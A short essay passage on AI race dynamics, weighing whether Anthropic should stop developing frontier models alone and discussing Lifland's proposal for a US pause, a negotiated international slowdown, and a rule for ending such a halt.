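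Whether one company should stop alone depends partly on how much its presence speeds up the others. A reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to do so by supposing that things go well with about 80% probability if Anthropic builds the technology first, and 60% if somebody else does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first, staying in the race raises the overall chance from 60% to about 67%. But if its presence makes everyone hurry enough to lower both probabilities by more than seven points, it would do better to leave. Amodei admits that Anthropic's lead accelerates the field, but nobody has measured by how much.

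Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if China were determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

An agreed halt would also need a rule for ending it. MIRI's researchers want the halt to last until development can continue without catastrophic risk, but alignment researchers may not be able to learn everything they need from the models that exist when it begins. In 2023 Amodei made this argument against pausing, but it is weaker now that he calls the models of 2026 an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well.
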